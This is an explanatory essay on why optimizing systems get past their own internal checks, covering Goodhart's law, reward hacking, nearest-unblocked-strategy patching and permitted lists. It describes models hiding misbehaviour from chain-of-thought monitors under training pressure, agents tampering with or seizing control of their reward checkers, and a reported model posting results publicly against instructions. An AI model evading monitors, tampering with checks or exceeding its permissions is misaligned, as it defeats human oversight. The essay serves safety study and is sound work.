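# Why optimizers get around their own internal checks

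## What an internal check is and how it comes under optimization pressure

An internal check is a part of a system that evaluates the system's own plans, thoughts or outputs. Such checks are common in artificial intelligence. A program that writes code may run tests on each draft before returning one. When OpenAI released its language model GPT-5 in 2025, it added monitors that screen the model's answers for dangerous biological and chemical information and withhold what they flag (Schulz 2025, *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*).

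Checks of this kind tend to fail when the rest of the system searches hard for options that score well. This can happen even when nothing in the system is trying to defeat them.

### A planner and a checker

Suppose a chemical company uses a program to cut the cost of running one of its plants. One part of the program, the planner, draws up plans, such as changing a supplier, running the furnace at night, or putting off a repair. It ranks the plans by how much money it predicts each would save. Another part, the checker, reads each plan and rejects any that would injure workers or poison the river. The company carries out the highest-ranked plan that the checker accepts.

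The planner is an optimizer, a process that searches among options for those that score well on an objective, the quantity it uses to rank them. Here the objective is the predicted saving. The options can be plans, single actions, or settings of a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine how the network behaves. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) add that a system is an optimizer only if the search runs inside it. Their counterexample is a bottle cap, which keeps water in but does no searching, because its designer did that. Many neural networks are like the cap. The training algorithm is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights, but the network it produces, such as one that sorts photographs, may only apply what that search found. A check can therefore come under pressure from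 the process that built a system as well as from a search that the system runs.

A false pass is a bad option that the check accepts, such as a harmful plan. The opposite error, rejecting a harmless plan, costs the company some money but is easier to tolerate. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) point out in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that a system can make up for wrongful rejections by generating more candidates, but that this doesn't help it tell false passes from good options.

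Optimization pressure is how strongly a process favours options that score higher. A planner applies far more of it when comparing ten million plans than when comparing ten. For language models, researchers often measure it by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is how far the model's distribution of answers has moved from where it started. If a system draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for a thousand answers and 10 for sixty thousand. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) treats a cap on this divergence as a limit on the pressure. However, the divergence is a poor measure for comparing different methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that training a model produced far more divergence than picking the best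 of n answers did, for a similar amount of optimization.

### Veto, penalty and score

A check can act on a search in three ways, and which one it uses affects what gets past it. U(x) is the saving the planner predicts from plan x.

The checker in the example can veto plans, and the system picks the plan with the largest U(x) among those the checker accepts. A single harmful plan that the checker wrongly accepts will defeat it if that plan saves more than every harmless plan on the list.

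With a penalty, the system picks the plan with the largest U(x) − λP(x), where P(x) is the checker's estimate of harm and λ sets how heavily that harm counts. A harmful plan can win even if the checker makes no mistake. For example, a plan that saves five million and draws a penalty of three million still beats a harmless plan that saves one million. A large enough λ prevents this by making the penalty almost a veto. The harmful plans that can still win are those whose harm the checker wrongly estimates as near zero.

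When the check is a score, the system ranks its options by that score. The company might drop the savings figure and have an evaluator rate each plan for overall merit, and any plan the evaluator overrates would then move up the list. Reward models, which are networks that predict which of two answers a person would prefer, are checks of this kind. Gao and colleagues studied them by using one large reward model in place of human judgement, training smaller ones to imitate it, and selecting answers by the smaller models' scores. As optimization pressure increased, the quality of the answers, as measured by the large model, first rose and then fell. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a proxy (a measurable stand-in for a goal) to stop tracking the goal once something optimizes the proxy.

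A score can be a weaker or a stronger check than an accept-or-reject decision, depending on how reliable the highest scores are. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows that this reliability matters for a system that submits its top-scoring answer, while a system that picks at random among accepted answers is right as often as accepted answers are correct on average. On a set of mathematics problems, submitting the answer with the highest combined score from many verifiers was right 86 to 93 per cent of the time, compared with about 81 per cent for acceptance by language-model judges. On a set of hard science questions, the same scoring method was right about 43 per cent of the time, which was worse than using one judge once.

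### Where the pressure comes from

The most visible source of optimization pressure is the search at run time. Each time the checker rejects a plan, the system moves on to the next best, which may well be the nearest unblocked strategy, meaning the plan most like the forbidden one among those the prohibition fails to cover. This requires no change to the planner, which learns nothing from the rejection.

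Training applies pressure more slowly, by changing the planner. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a reward, a number that scores how well they went. An algorithm then adjusts the system's weights to make high-reward actions more likely. The reward is meant to track success at the task, and may come from a test, a rule or a reward model. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high reward without achieving what the reward stood for, such as writing code that passes the tests but does not work.

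If the company adds the checker's verdict to the planner's reward, each update shifts the planner towards plans that the checker accepts, whether they are harmless or only look harmless. Such a check is in the loop, meaning its verdicts influence which options or trained models are kept. A held-out check is used only to judge the result.

One kind of check on a language model reads its chain of thought, the written reasoning that the model produces before its answer. Developers commonly train this reasoning by reinforcement learning on the final answer, as Schulz describes, which makes whatever reasoning led to a good answer more likely. Another kind of check is a probe, a small classifier that detects a property from a network's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. A probe might estimate whether a model is treating a statement as false. Both kinds of check read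 traces left by the model's computation, and training can alter those traces.

Developers themselves are an easily overlooked source of pressure. Schulz distinguishes this pressure from training against a monitor. Even if the monitor's verdicts never enter the reward, developers may patch the problems it finds, choose training methods by its results and suppress the outputs it flags. Each step removes faults the monitor can detect and leaves the others in place.

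A little arithmetic shows how much plain retrying can do. Say the checker has caught the planner proposing harmful plans, and the company retrains it until the checker is satisfied. Each retraining cures the fault with a probability of 20 per cent. The checker accepts 95 per cent of the cured planners and 10 per cent of the uncured ones. Let a be the chance that one attempt yields a planner that is both cured and accepted (0.19), and s the chance that it yields an accepted planner of either sort (0.27). If the attempts are independent, a formula of Iyengar's gives the chance of ending up with a cured planner after at most N attempts:

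(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

With one attempt, the company has an 8 per cent chance of accepting an uncured planner, and it usually accepts nothing. With up to ten attempts, it almost certainly accepts something, and its chance of accepting an uncured planner rises to about 28 per cent. However many attempts it makes, its chance of accepting a cured planner cannot exceed a/s, about 70 per cent. Stroebl and colleagues found the same kind of limit when language models resampled code until it passed a set of tests. When they penalised wrong code that passed, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with no penalty for computing.

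### How a check fails

In the simplest failure, the search finds something the checker misses. Suppose the checker's list of dangers leaves out a valve that sticks only in hard frost. A plan that puts off inspecting the valve saves money, so it ranks high, and the checker accepts it. The gap was there from the start, but a planner that compared few plans might never have come across it.

The system might also tamper with the check by altering or disabling it. For example, the planner might propose replacing the file that holds the checker's list of dangers because it predicts that more profitable plans would then go through. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe an agent with one part that forms beliefs and another that acts and measures its success by those beliefs. If the acting part becomes much more capable than the other, it may do better by fooling the belief-forming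 part than by succeeding. They admit that it is not very realistic to treat an agent's parts as small agents with their own goals, but they find the problem hard to eliminate by design. In their other example, a box built into the agent issues its rewards. Even if the box punished attempts to modify it, an agent that understood its situation would still have a motive to take control of the box.

The third failure happens during training, when the system changes until the check no longer detects what it used to. Suppose the checker reads the planner's notes and lowers the planner's reward whenever they mention an injury. Training will make such notes rarer, but the planner can get there either by dropping the dangerous plans or by keeping them and leaving the injuries out of its notes. The checker gives both the same reward. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*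 (2026) gathers earlier experiments showing that including a chain-of-thought monitor in the reward can lead a model to keep misbehaving while its reasoning stops showing it. For monitors that read activations, the outcome depends on how strong the detector is, how far training restrains the model from changing, and how much optimization pressure there is.

Of these failures, only tampering requires a system that represents the check as an obstacle. The planner must model the checker as part of the world and predict what would happen if the checker were different. (A blind search could also stumble on an action that crashes the checker, but that is better described as another case the checker failed to catch.) The other failures require only selection. A ranking by savings can put a false pass at the top, and a training algorithm can keep the weights that earn reward, even if nothing in the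 system represents the goal of getting past the checker.

Good evidence that a planner has no model of its checker, or no aim of evading it, would be a reason not to expect deliberate tampering, but it would not change how likely the other two failures are.

### Why a good record may not carry over

Companies usually test a check before relying on it, and the test may use plans that did not come from a search, such as plans written by staff or a random sample. Suppose 5 per cent of such plans are harmful and the checker catches 99 per cent of the harmful ones. Out of 10,000 plans, 500 are harmful, and the checker accepts five of these along with all 9,500 harmless plans. A manager who picks accepted plans at random will get a harmful one about once in 1,900 picks, so the checker seems excellent.

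The planner takes the accepted plan with the largest saving. If harm and savings were unrelated, its choice would be no riskier than the manager's. In practice they are often connected, since skipping safety work saves money. If one of the five false passes offers the largest saving on the list, the planner picks it every time, even though the checker's 99 per cent figure is still correct. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is very likely safe, but optimizing as hard as possible might mean choosing only from bad ones. The risk also depends on the size of the search, since a list of ten plans has only about one chance in 200 of containing a false pass.

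A second reason for caution is that a more capable source may produce bad options that are harder to catch. Iyengar measured how often wrong programs passed a fixed set of tests, using a longer set to establish which programs were wrong. For the weak model Vicuna-7B, 1.5 per cent of the wrong programs passed. For the much stronger GPT-4o, the figure was 31 per cent, and across 17 models the rate rose almost in step with ability. Stroebl and colleagues report that weaker models have the bigger problem with false passes, but they mostly measure the share of passing programs that are wrong, so both findings can be true. If a weak model writes 90 wrong programs in 100 and 2 per cent of them pass the tests, about 15 per cent of its passing programs are wrong. If a strong model writes 10 wrong programs in 100 and 30 per cent of them pass, the share is about 3 per cent.

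None of these models was searching for gaps in the tests, so the figures do not measure the effect of such a search. They do show that a check's error rate depends on the source of the answers, and can become badly out of date when the source changes. Adjusting the check's threshold may fix part of the problem. Iyengar studied 19 reward models that accept any answer scoring above a threshold, and 16 of them accepted wrong answers from the stronger of two models more often than wrong answers from the weaker one. The difference disappeared after he set a separate threshold for each of the two models so that equal shares of their correct answers passed. This fix requires a sample of answers from the new source that have already been graded accurately by other means, and it cannot be applied to tests that only pass or fail, because they have no threshold.

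## Why a search settles next to whatever is forbidden

A ban on one plan does nothing about the features that made the plan score well. Other plans usually share most of those features, so when a checker rejects the planner's favourite, the next plan in the ranking is often a close relative. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* treats this as a foreseeable result of correcting a system one prohibition at a time. (Arbital is a reference site on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want.)

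### Producing happiness

In Arbital's example, programmers give an AI system the objective of human happiness, which they define over states of the human brain. At first the system organises files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. The programmers are pleased, so they improve the system and give it more computing power. It then starts to find options that were previously beyond it, and the programmers prohibit each one as it finds it.

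| Plan that now scores highest | What the programmers then prohibit |
|---|---|
| Give people heroin | The system giving people heroin |
| Give people cocaine | The system giving people any drug on the official schedule |
| Research a new happiness drug that is on no list | The system forcibly giving people any psychoactive drug |
| Build a separate machine that administers heroin | Machines of any kind forcibly giving people heroin |
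| Pay humans to administer heroin | Anyone giving people such drugs against their will, with an exception for the better psychiatric hospitals |
| Run an advertising campaign for voluntary heroin use | AI systems persuading people to use drugs |

After the last prohibition, the system goes back to taking out the garbage, and all seems well. But it keeps getting more capable until the programmers can no longer edit it if it resists. It then finds a way to alter people's brains so that they produce extreme amounts of their own opiates, and to look after the twitching bodies. None of the prohibitions covers this, because nobody is administering a drug.

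The example gives the programmers favorable conditions. They see each plan before the system carries it out, the system does not deceive them, and until the last round it lets them change its objective. Arbital concedes that the story might end well if the system kept checking new plans with its users and accepting their corrections, but advises against relying on that. The prohibitions fail because each one concerns an incidental feature of the plan, such as which drug it uses, who administers it or whether the recipient agrees, while the brain state that earns the score stays the same.

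### The general form

Suppose option X scores highest on the system's objective U. People dislike X, so they subtract from U a penalty P meant to cover X and everything bad that resembles it. P lowers the score of each option it covers and leaves other scores unchanged, so the system ranks the uncovered options exactly as before. If options very similar to X score almost as well as X on U, and P misses even one of them, that one is likely to become the new optimum.

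Suppose the chemical company's plant has to get rid of waste solvent. Tipping it into the river at night would save $100,000 a year. Tipping it into a ditch that drains into the river would save $99,000, paying a haulier who tips it into the river would save $98,000, and keeping it in a leaking tank on the bank would save $97,000. Recycling the solvent would save $60,000, and it is the only one of these plans the company would accept if it understood them all.

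When the company bans tipping waste into the river, the planner proposes the ditch. When the company bans the ditch, the planner proposes the haulier, and after a ban on the haulier it proposes the tank. After these three bans, the solvent still ends up in the river, and the planner's chosen plan is worth only 3 less than the original 100. The planner chooses recycling once the company bans the tank as well. In general, it chooses the acceptable plan only when the company has banned every bad plan worth more than 60. If there were forty such plans and the company had banned thirty-nine, the planner would choose the fortieth, however harsh the penalties on the others.

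The result depends on the gap between the bad plans and the acceptable one. If recycling saved 98.5, two bans would be enough to make it the winning plan, and it looks nothing like the forbidden one. The search takes the next-best option, which resembles the forbidden one only if no different option scores as well. Stuart Armstrong's *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gives a reason to expect a resemblance in many cases. The system was attempting the forbidden behaviour, so that behaviour probably scored highly, and similar behaviours are likely to score highly too.

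A ban can also appear to work for a while. Suppose the planner has so far found only river tipping and recycling. The company bans river tipping, the planner chooses recycling, and the company concludes that it has solved the problem. The next year it installs a faster planner, which finds the ditch and drops recycling. In Arbital's general form of the problem, the system settles on something acceptable after each patch, and the trouble returns when its range of options grows. Arbital therefore raises a concern about developers whose incentive is to remove whatever is visibly wrong with today's system, since the result may not stay safe as the system becomes more capable.

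### When the problem arises

Arbital gives three preconditions:

- The system is a consequentialist, meaning that it chooses actions for their results, or it runs some other search that can move from a blocked option to a similar one meeting the same criterion.
- The search covers a rich domain, one with too many relevant alternatives for people to be sure they have described them all.
- The people in charge have no complete specification of what they value in that domain.

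A companion entry, *Rich domain*, defines richness relative to human intelligence. A domain is rich to the extent that its strategies are too numerous and irregular for people to search through all the best ones, and that people can't easily use what they know about how it works to rule out a particular event or the achievement of a particular goal. The entry's spectrum runs from abstract tic-tac-toe to the real world.

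As an abstract game, tic-tac-toe is not a rich domain. Suppose a program searches for good opening moves and its owner forbids the top left corner. The program can open in another corner, which is just as good by symmetry. That move is a nearest unblocked strategy, but the owner can see all such moves in advance and can rule out the corners with four bans. Arbital's own example is a ban on the centre square. Anyone can check that none of the other eight squares works almost like the centre while falling outside the definition of "centre".

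People cannot examine every line of play in chess, but the rules state exactly which final positions count as wins, so a program that searches for checkmate does not need a growing list of forbidden bad moves. Arbital, however, imagines an early chess program that keeps throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board for some strange reason. If its programmers forbid that, it may start throwing the queen onto the left edge for the same reason. Winning is fully defined here too, but the program chooses its moves by a poor estimate of what leads to a win.

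Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists further ways to win in chess against a person in a room, including drugging the opponent, bribing the referees and switching pieces while the opponent is looking away. The rules define checkmate, but they do not cover everything the program's owner cares about. A ban on bribing referees would leave many similar options open.

A reader's comment on Armstrong's post cites a real case. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat used his program Eurisko to design fleets for a naval war game. The rules required each fleet to hold back some of its tonnage as fuel tenders. Eurisko's designs used warships as the tenders, so they could trade places with damaged ships from the front line. The tournament directors changed the rules to slow these exchanges from 1982 onward. By Lenat's account, the changes opened more loopholes than they closed, and one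 new trick was a ship that sank itself when damaged to avoid slowing the fleet. Lenat worked on the designs with the program, so the search was partly human.

**Legal avoidance by firms.** According to Arbital, people obeying the law are a poor analogy for a mathematical algorithm, but their behaviour is still evidence that the argument applies in practice. A firm searches for profit in a rich domain of possible products and transactions, and no statute sets out everything its drafters care about.

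In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia then developed two chips, the A800 and H800, to comply with the new limits, Export Compliance Daily reports. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, revised the rule to cover them. According to BIS, the revision stopped using the speed of a chip's connections to identify restricted chips and added a threshold for performance density "designed to preempt future workarounds". Nvidia responded by designing three new chips for the Chinese market (Martin 2023, *‘We cannot let China get these chips’*). The Economist's *Picking losers* points out that the government took a year to close the earlier workaround, while Nvidia started on a slightly weaker chip immediately.

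All three preconditions hold here, and the expected pattern followed. Still, these bans may have achieved more than the ones at the chemical plant. A weaker chip gives China less computing power, so a government trying to slow a rival can count each round of bans as a partial success, but dumping into the ditch harms the river as much as dumping directly into it. A patch therefore achieves more when the nearby option that is still profitable does less harm than the banned one.

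Tax avoidance involves a much larger search. Bruce Schneier's *Hacking the Tax Code* describes tax lawyers and accountants going through every line of the code for loopholes, and cites estimates that American companies avoided nearly 200 billion dollars of tax in 2017. Lobbyists had some of the loopholes put in deliberately, so only part of that sum comes from loopholes the drafters failed to foresee. *Can we rely on law* argues that careful drafting and later amendments limit loopholes, although they work slowly and let some through. This is a more hopeful view of patching than Arbital's.

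### Whether a capable system would see the point

US export controls on chips had traditionally set a technical limit, and Nvidia was designing chips that fell just below it. Tom's Hardware's *US govt warns that sanctions swerving GPUs will fall under their control* (2023) reports that Gina Raimondo, then US Commerce Secretary, proposed instead to tell companies which abilities the government intended to deny China. Nvidia replied that it was following the government's "clear guidelines".

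The same idea provides an objection to the happiness example, which is that a capable system should understand what a prohibition is for. A comment on Armstrong's post describes a child who breaks a white vase while sweeping his grandfather's shop. When his grandfather yells at him, the child does not conclude that he may break everything else. The commenter asks why an AI system with human-level ability would take the reprimand any more literally.

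Armstrong proposes having the system learn from its patches. He describes a cleaning robot that rushes its work and knocks over a white vase. Its owners forbid it to break white vases, then blue ones after it breaks one of those, then red ones, black ones and so on. Armstrong would have the robot treat these patches as examples and infer the general rule that it shouldn't break vases. Even the first patch requires some learning of this kind, because the robot has to recognise white vases in any place and any light. He hopes the method could extend much further, so that a system with patches against vacuuming the cat, bleaching paintings and obeying drunk people might infer that it should not imprison small children.

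If the planner at the chemical plant learned this way, it would take the ban on river tipping as evidence that the company wants to keep solvent out of the river. It would lower its scores for the ditch, the haulier and the tank together, and recycling would rank first after one ban.

Researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI have proposed assistance games, which work on a related principle. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates them with a babysitting robot whose objective is to satisfy a mother's wishes, which it has to discover. She barricades the door and screams at it not to take the children to the park. An ordinary planner might look for another way out of the house. This robot instead revises its estimate of what she wants, so it no longer has a reason to go.

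It is hard to get the system to learn the intended rule. One reader of Armstrong's post is optimistic because neural networks tend to fit simple patterns before complicated ones, and "break no vases" is simpler than a list of colours. Another replies that this helps only when the intended rule is the simpler one. If people reward a system by pressing a button, the simplest explanation may be that the reward comes from the button press, and a system that learned this would have a reason to take control of the button. Armstrong asks whether a system could learn from patches without just learning to manipulate the people who issue them.

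In a later comment, apparently his, Armstrong wrote that he no longer really agrees with the post, but he didn't say which parts he had given up. He went on to work on concept extrapolation, the problem of extending a concept sensibly to situations unlike those in which a system learned it. Episode 18 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2022) is about this work and includes the example of deciding whether a new combination of sausage and bread counts as a hot dog.

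Arbital's *Complexity of value* answers the objection by distinguishing facts from values. It suggests that working out facts has a simple core, which is to prefer simpler hypotheses and those that fit the evidence. A system that learns this core on one set of questions can apply it to very different ones. Human brains evolved to answer questions such as where to find fruit, but they could also discover general relativity. Values, on this account, have no such core. They consist of many independent parts, so a system that behaves well in three kinds of situation may go wrong in a fourth.

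"Poisonous" is a single word, but an exact description of which molecules are poisonous would be very long. "Low-value" covers even more. If programmers could give a system the full concept of "low-value", they could tell it to pursue its goal but not in any low-value way, and that one instruction would exclude every bad variant. According to Arbital, examples probably can't convey the concept. In Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, a system learns to make burritos from good and bad samples. If one bad sample contains botulinum toxin, the system may still not learn to avoid ricin, and if the samples include both poisons, it may still not learn to avoid radioactive iodine.

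*Complexity of value* makes a similar point with an imagined 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness. A set of labelled examples might leave 50 of the bytes ambiguous. The missing part could be the requirement that somebody is conscious to experience the happiness, and a system without it might achieve none of the intended value rather than 95 per cent.

This is a weak argument against a system's ability to understand a prohibition. Which substances are poisonous and what people meant by a ban are both questions of fact, and Arbital itself expects capable systems to do well on factual questions. A system that knew toxicology and gave weight to the health of the person eating the burrito would not need a separate example for ricin.

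Arbital's argument is stronger on whether the system will use that understanding when it ranks plans. Nvidia almost certainly knew the purpose of the export controls, but knowing it did not make a chip just below the limit less profitable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a long-running model was told to post its results only to Slack, but submitted them to a public code repository because the benchmark's instructions asked for that. According to the report, the company paused internal use of the model because of incidents like this.

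*Complexity of value* argues against simple goals that programmers write by hand, and holds that complex values require either value learning or a system that models what its users mean. The argument therefore counts against a fixed objective with a list of exceptions, and against inferring a whole set of values from a few patches. It leaves open whether much richer training would teach a system what people want.

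In the discussion below Arbital's article, a commenter addressed as Paul raises a different objection, that maximising one thing while ruling out some bad solutions with improvised penalties is so plainly hopeless that reasonable developers won't try it. He therefore sees the problem as an argument against that design rather than a difficulty future developers will face. The reply is that even systems built on other principles will probably end up maximising something over a rich space at some point. The two sides disagree about how many future systems will search in this way, but neither believes that a list of prohibitions would make such a system safe.

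### Listing what is allowed

Arbital concludes that a system should choose among strategies that people have actively approved, rather than among all conceivable strategies minus a list of forbidden ones. Computer security has a similar principle of basing access on permission rather than exclusion. One advantage is that a gap in a permitted list blocks a harmless plan, and somebody who wanted that plan is likely to complain, whereas a gap in a forbidden list lets a harmful plan through, possibly without anyone noticing.

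Suppose the chemical company permits only disposal methods it has already reviewed, including recycling. The ditch and the leaking tank are not on the list, so the rule excludes them and leaves recycling available, even if nobody at the company has ever thought of the ditch.

A permitted list also rules out good plans. Say the planner finds a harmless way to run the process with less solvent, which would save 90 thousand dollars a year. It isn't on the list, so the company gets recycling instead and forgoes 30 thousand dollars a year. This loss tends to grow with the planner's ability, because the main reason to use a powerful search is to find plans that nobody has thought of, and a permitted list leaves those out.

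People cannot list every action in advance, so a useful list of permitted actions has to consist of categories, and someone has to decide how broad they are. Arbital illustrates this choice with a guessing game in which the answer is yes for 3, 5, 13 and 19, and no for 4, 14 and 28. The rule "all odd numbers" fits these answers, but it also admits −1 and 9 to the power of 999. "All odd numbers between 3 and 19" fits them too and admits far less. A list of just the four approved numbers also fits, but it allows nothing new. Arbital proposes using a conservative concept, which is a simple rule that admits as few cases as possible. A system planning conservatively would make a burrito by buying ingredients and cooking them, as people usually do, rather than building one with nanomachines.

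The system could also flag an unusual step and ask a person to approve it, instead of discarding the whole plan. This might keep the plan worth 90, but it would take the reviewer's time, and the reviewer could make a mistake. Similarly, under the revised chip rule, exporters must notify BIS about certain chips that fall just short of the restrictions.

In *Worrying about the Vase*, TurnTrout proposes a permitted list for side effects alone. The system keeps its ordinary objective but is also penalised for any change to its surroundings that is not on the list. The cleaning robot would then need no separate patch for each colour of vase. A commenter objects that the proposal has the same sorts of problems as other attempts to define low impact. The discussion also covers "clinginess", a tendency for a system to stop people from making changes because the penalty counts those changes too.

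Permitted categories can also contain bad options. Arbital gives the example of a conservative planner whose objective is to produce smiles. Instead of inventing new drugs, it might use existing ones such as heroin, which are familiar but still harmful. Arbital acknowledges that enough optimization pressure may find a dangerous case inside a conservative category. Plans made only of permitted steps can also add up to a forbidden result.

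At the chemical plant, putting "hire a contractor to remove the waste" on the permitted list would allow the planner to hire a haulier who dumps solvent into the river, even though the entry looks safe. The planner will choose him over an honest contractor because he is cheaper. The company could narrow the entry to three contractors whose sites it has inspected. That would exclude the haulier, but also any honest contractor outside the three who offers a better price.

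## How selection picks out a checker's errors

Any plan the checker wrongly approves, like the one with the dishonest haulier, can be chosen if it saves enough, even if it doesn't resemble anything the company has banned. How often this happens depends on the checker's accuracy and on how many plans the planner compares.

### The effect of comparing more plans

Suppose that 1 plan in 100 is harmful, that every harmful plan saves more than every harmless one, and that the checker misses 1 harmful plan in 100. A random plan is then a false pass with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. If the planner compares N independent plans, the chance that it meets at least one false pass is

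1 − (1 − 0.0001)^N

Whenever the planner meets one, it picks it, because the false passes save more than anything else the checker has accepted.

| Plans compared | Chance of picking a harmful plan |
|---|---|
| 100 | about 1% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% |

To compare 100,000 plans at a risk of 1 per cent, the company would need a checker that misses only 1 harmful plan in 100,000. A search a thousand times larger therefore requires a miss rate a thousand times lower.

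The formula treats each plan as an independent random draw, but a real planner often produces many versions of one idea. Suppose the 100,000 plans are 100 ideas in 1,000 versions each, and the checker is right or wrong about all versions of an idea together. The planner has then made only 100 independent draws, and the risk is about 1 per cent.

Dependence can also raise the risk. Many planners build new plans out of their best earlier ones, which in this example would lead them towards harmful plans. If half the plans were harmful, each plan would have a 0.005 probability of being a false pass, and comparing just 100 of them would carry a risk of 39 per cent. The checker's misses may also cluster. A checker that misses the frost-prone valve will miss it every time, so a planner that has found this gap once can use it again.

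A miss rate of 1 in 100 is optimistic by current standards. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) tested how well detectors could pick out exploits in Terminal-Wrench, a collection of records of AI agents doing computer tasks. In 3,632 of the runs, the agent earned the reward through an exploit, so the task's own test wrongly passed it. When set to wrongly flag 5 per cent of the other runs, a small purpose-built detector caught 83 per cent of the exploits, and a language model acting as judge caught 71 per cent. With a miss rate of 17 per cent and 1 plan in 100 harmful, a planner would have a 16 per cent chance of picking a false pass when comparing 100 plans, and an 82 per cent chance when comparing 1,000.

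Both detectors scored about 0.95 on a common summary measure, the probability that a detector rates a random exploit as more suspicious than a random honest run, although the judge missed 29 per cent of the exploits and the small detector missed 17 per cent. The figures come from a preprint by a small company. The agents had instructions to cheat, so unprompted cheating may be easier or harder to catch. The experiment also measured misses on a fixed set of runs, without a search to select the ones a detector would miss.

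### Four ways a verdict stops tracking harm

The economist Charles Goodhart formulated Goodhart's law in 1975. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, recount that in the early 1970s several central banks tried to control inflation by choosing targets that had a stable relationship with it. In most cases the relationship broke down once the banks adopted the target. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

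*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind such failures: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. All four can affect a checker, because its verdict is a proxy for whether a plan is acceptable.

Regressional Goodhart comes from random error in the proxy. Suppose an evaluator rates each plan for overall merit, and its ratings equal true merit plus a random error. The top-rated plan is probably good, but the evaluator probably also overrated it. If merit and error both follow normal distributions with the same spread, a plan rated 4 points above average has an expected merit only 2 points above average. A plan rated 6 points above average is still better on average than one rated 4. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure.

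A company that knows how its evaluator's errors are distributed can correct for them, and the correction sometimes changes which plan it should choose. In an example adapted from Demski and Garrabrant, nearly all plans have merits within a few points of zero, and the evaluator's error is always plus or minus 10. A plan rated 11 then almost certainly has a merit of 1 and a plan rated −8 a merit of 2, so the second plan is the better choice. But the correction is often too hard to compute, and it works only if the company's assumptions about the errors are right.

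In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches options unlike the ones on which the proxy proved reliable. The checker might estimate harm to the river from the amount of warm water a plan discharges, using records in which a little more water killed a few more fish. The planner then proposes a discharge ten times larger than any on record, which would remove so much oxygen from the river that all the fish would die. A straight line fitted to the records would badly underestimate the harm.

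The relationship can also change abruptly. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than those it was built for. A checker relying on that gauge might approve crane work in a gale. Demski and Garrabrant point out that weak optimization may give little or no warning of such a failure because it never reaches the extreme cases.

Causal Goodhart occurs when somebody changes the proxy in a way that does not change the goal. Suppose well-managed plants file more inspection reports and have fewer accidents, so the checker accepts plans that involve many reports. This works reasonably well when the planner is choosing among existing plants, because the reports are a sign of good management. It fails if the planner has a badly managed plant file more reports, since the paperwork does not improve the management. Even a perfect understanding of the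 original relationship does not prevent such failures. In another example of Manheim and Garrabrant's, someone uses an accurate model to choose a windy area, then builds so many windmills there that they change the wind.

In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with different goals exploits the proxy. A haulier who works out which bids the checker overrates could submit only those, without falsifying anything. Incentives can produce the same result. According to a well-known and possibly untrue story, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it.

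An adversary can also come from inside the system. Demski and Garrabrant argue that a large enough space of options is bound to contain some that carry out adversarial strategies. One example would be a planner that aimed for the checker's approval. Such strategies are hard to find in tests, partly because a weak search may never reach them and an adversary has a reason to wait until testing is over. They think the four mechanisms tend to appear in a rough order as optimization gets stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, then adversarial. A company that has dealt with random error may therefore still face the other three when it installs a faster planner.

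The post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that this classification's "adversarial" category is too broad to be very useful, and that regressional error does not seem to be what Goodhart's original law was about. The second objection is persuasive in the normal-distribution example, because picking higher-rated plans still produces better plans, so the rating remains a useful guide despite being too optimistic. With other kinds of random error, though, picking the highest-rated plans can be worse than being less selective.

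### Why the largest errors matter most

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study a model in which M = G + ξ, where G is an option's true value, M is the measure used to select it, and ξ is an error independent of G. They keep only the options with the highest M and calculate what happens to G among them as the cut-off gets stricter.

Suppose half the company's plans have a merit of 10 and the other half have a merit of 0, and the evaluator scores each plan by adding a random error to its merit. To score above 30, a good plan needs an error above 20, and a bad plan needs an error above 30. The share of good plans among those scoring above 30 depends on how much rarer the larger error is. This is determined by the tail of the error distribution, which is how quickly the probability falls as errors get larger.

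The table gives the share of good plans among those rated above each cut-off. The normal errors average 0, with a standard deviation of 5. The exponential errors are always positive and average 5. The power-law errors are at least 5 and exceed any larger value x with probability (5/x)³.

| Cut-off | Normal errors | Exponential errors | Power-law errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 99% | 88% | 96% |
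| 20 | 99.9% | 88% | 89% |
| 30 | over 99.99% | 88% | 77% |
| 110 | over 99.99% | 88% | 57% |

If a checker's errors are normally distributed, very large errors are so rare that the higher a plan's rating, the stronger the evidence that the plan is good. If the errors are exponentially distributed, an extra 10 points of error is about seven times less likely, however large the error already is, so raising the cut-off from 15 to 110 doesn't make the selected plans any more likely to be good. If the errors follow a power law, an error above 110 is almost as likely as one above 100. A plan rated above 110 has then probably received a huge error, and a bad plan is nearly as likely as a good one to have received it.

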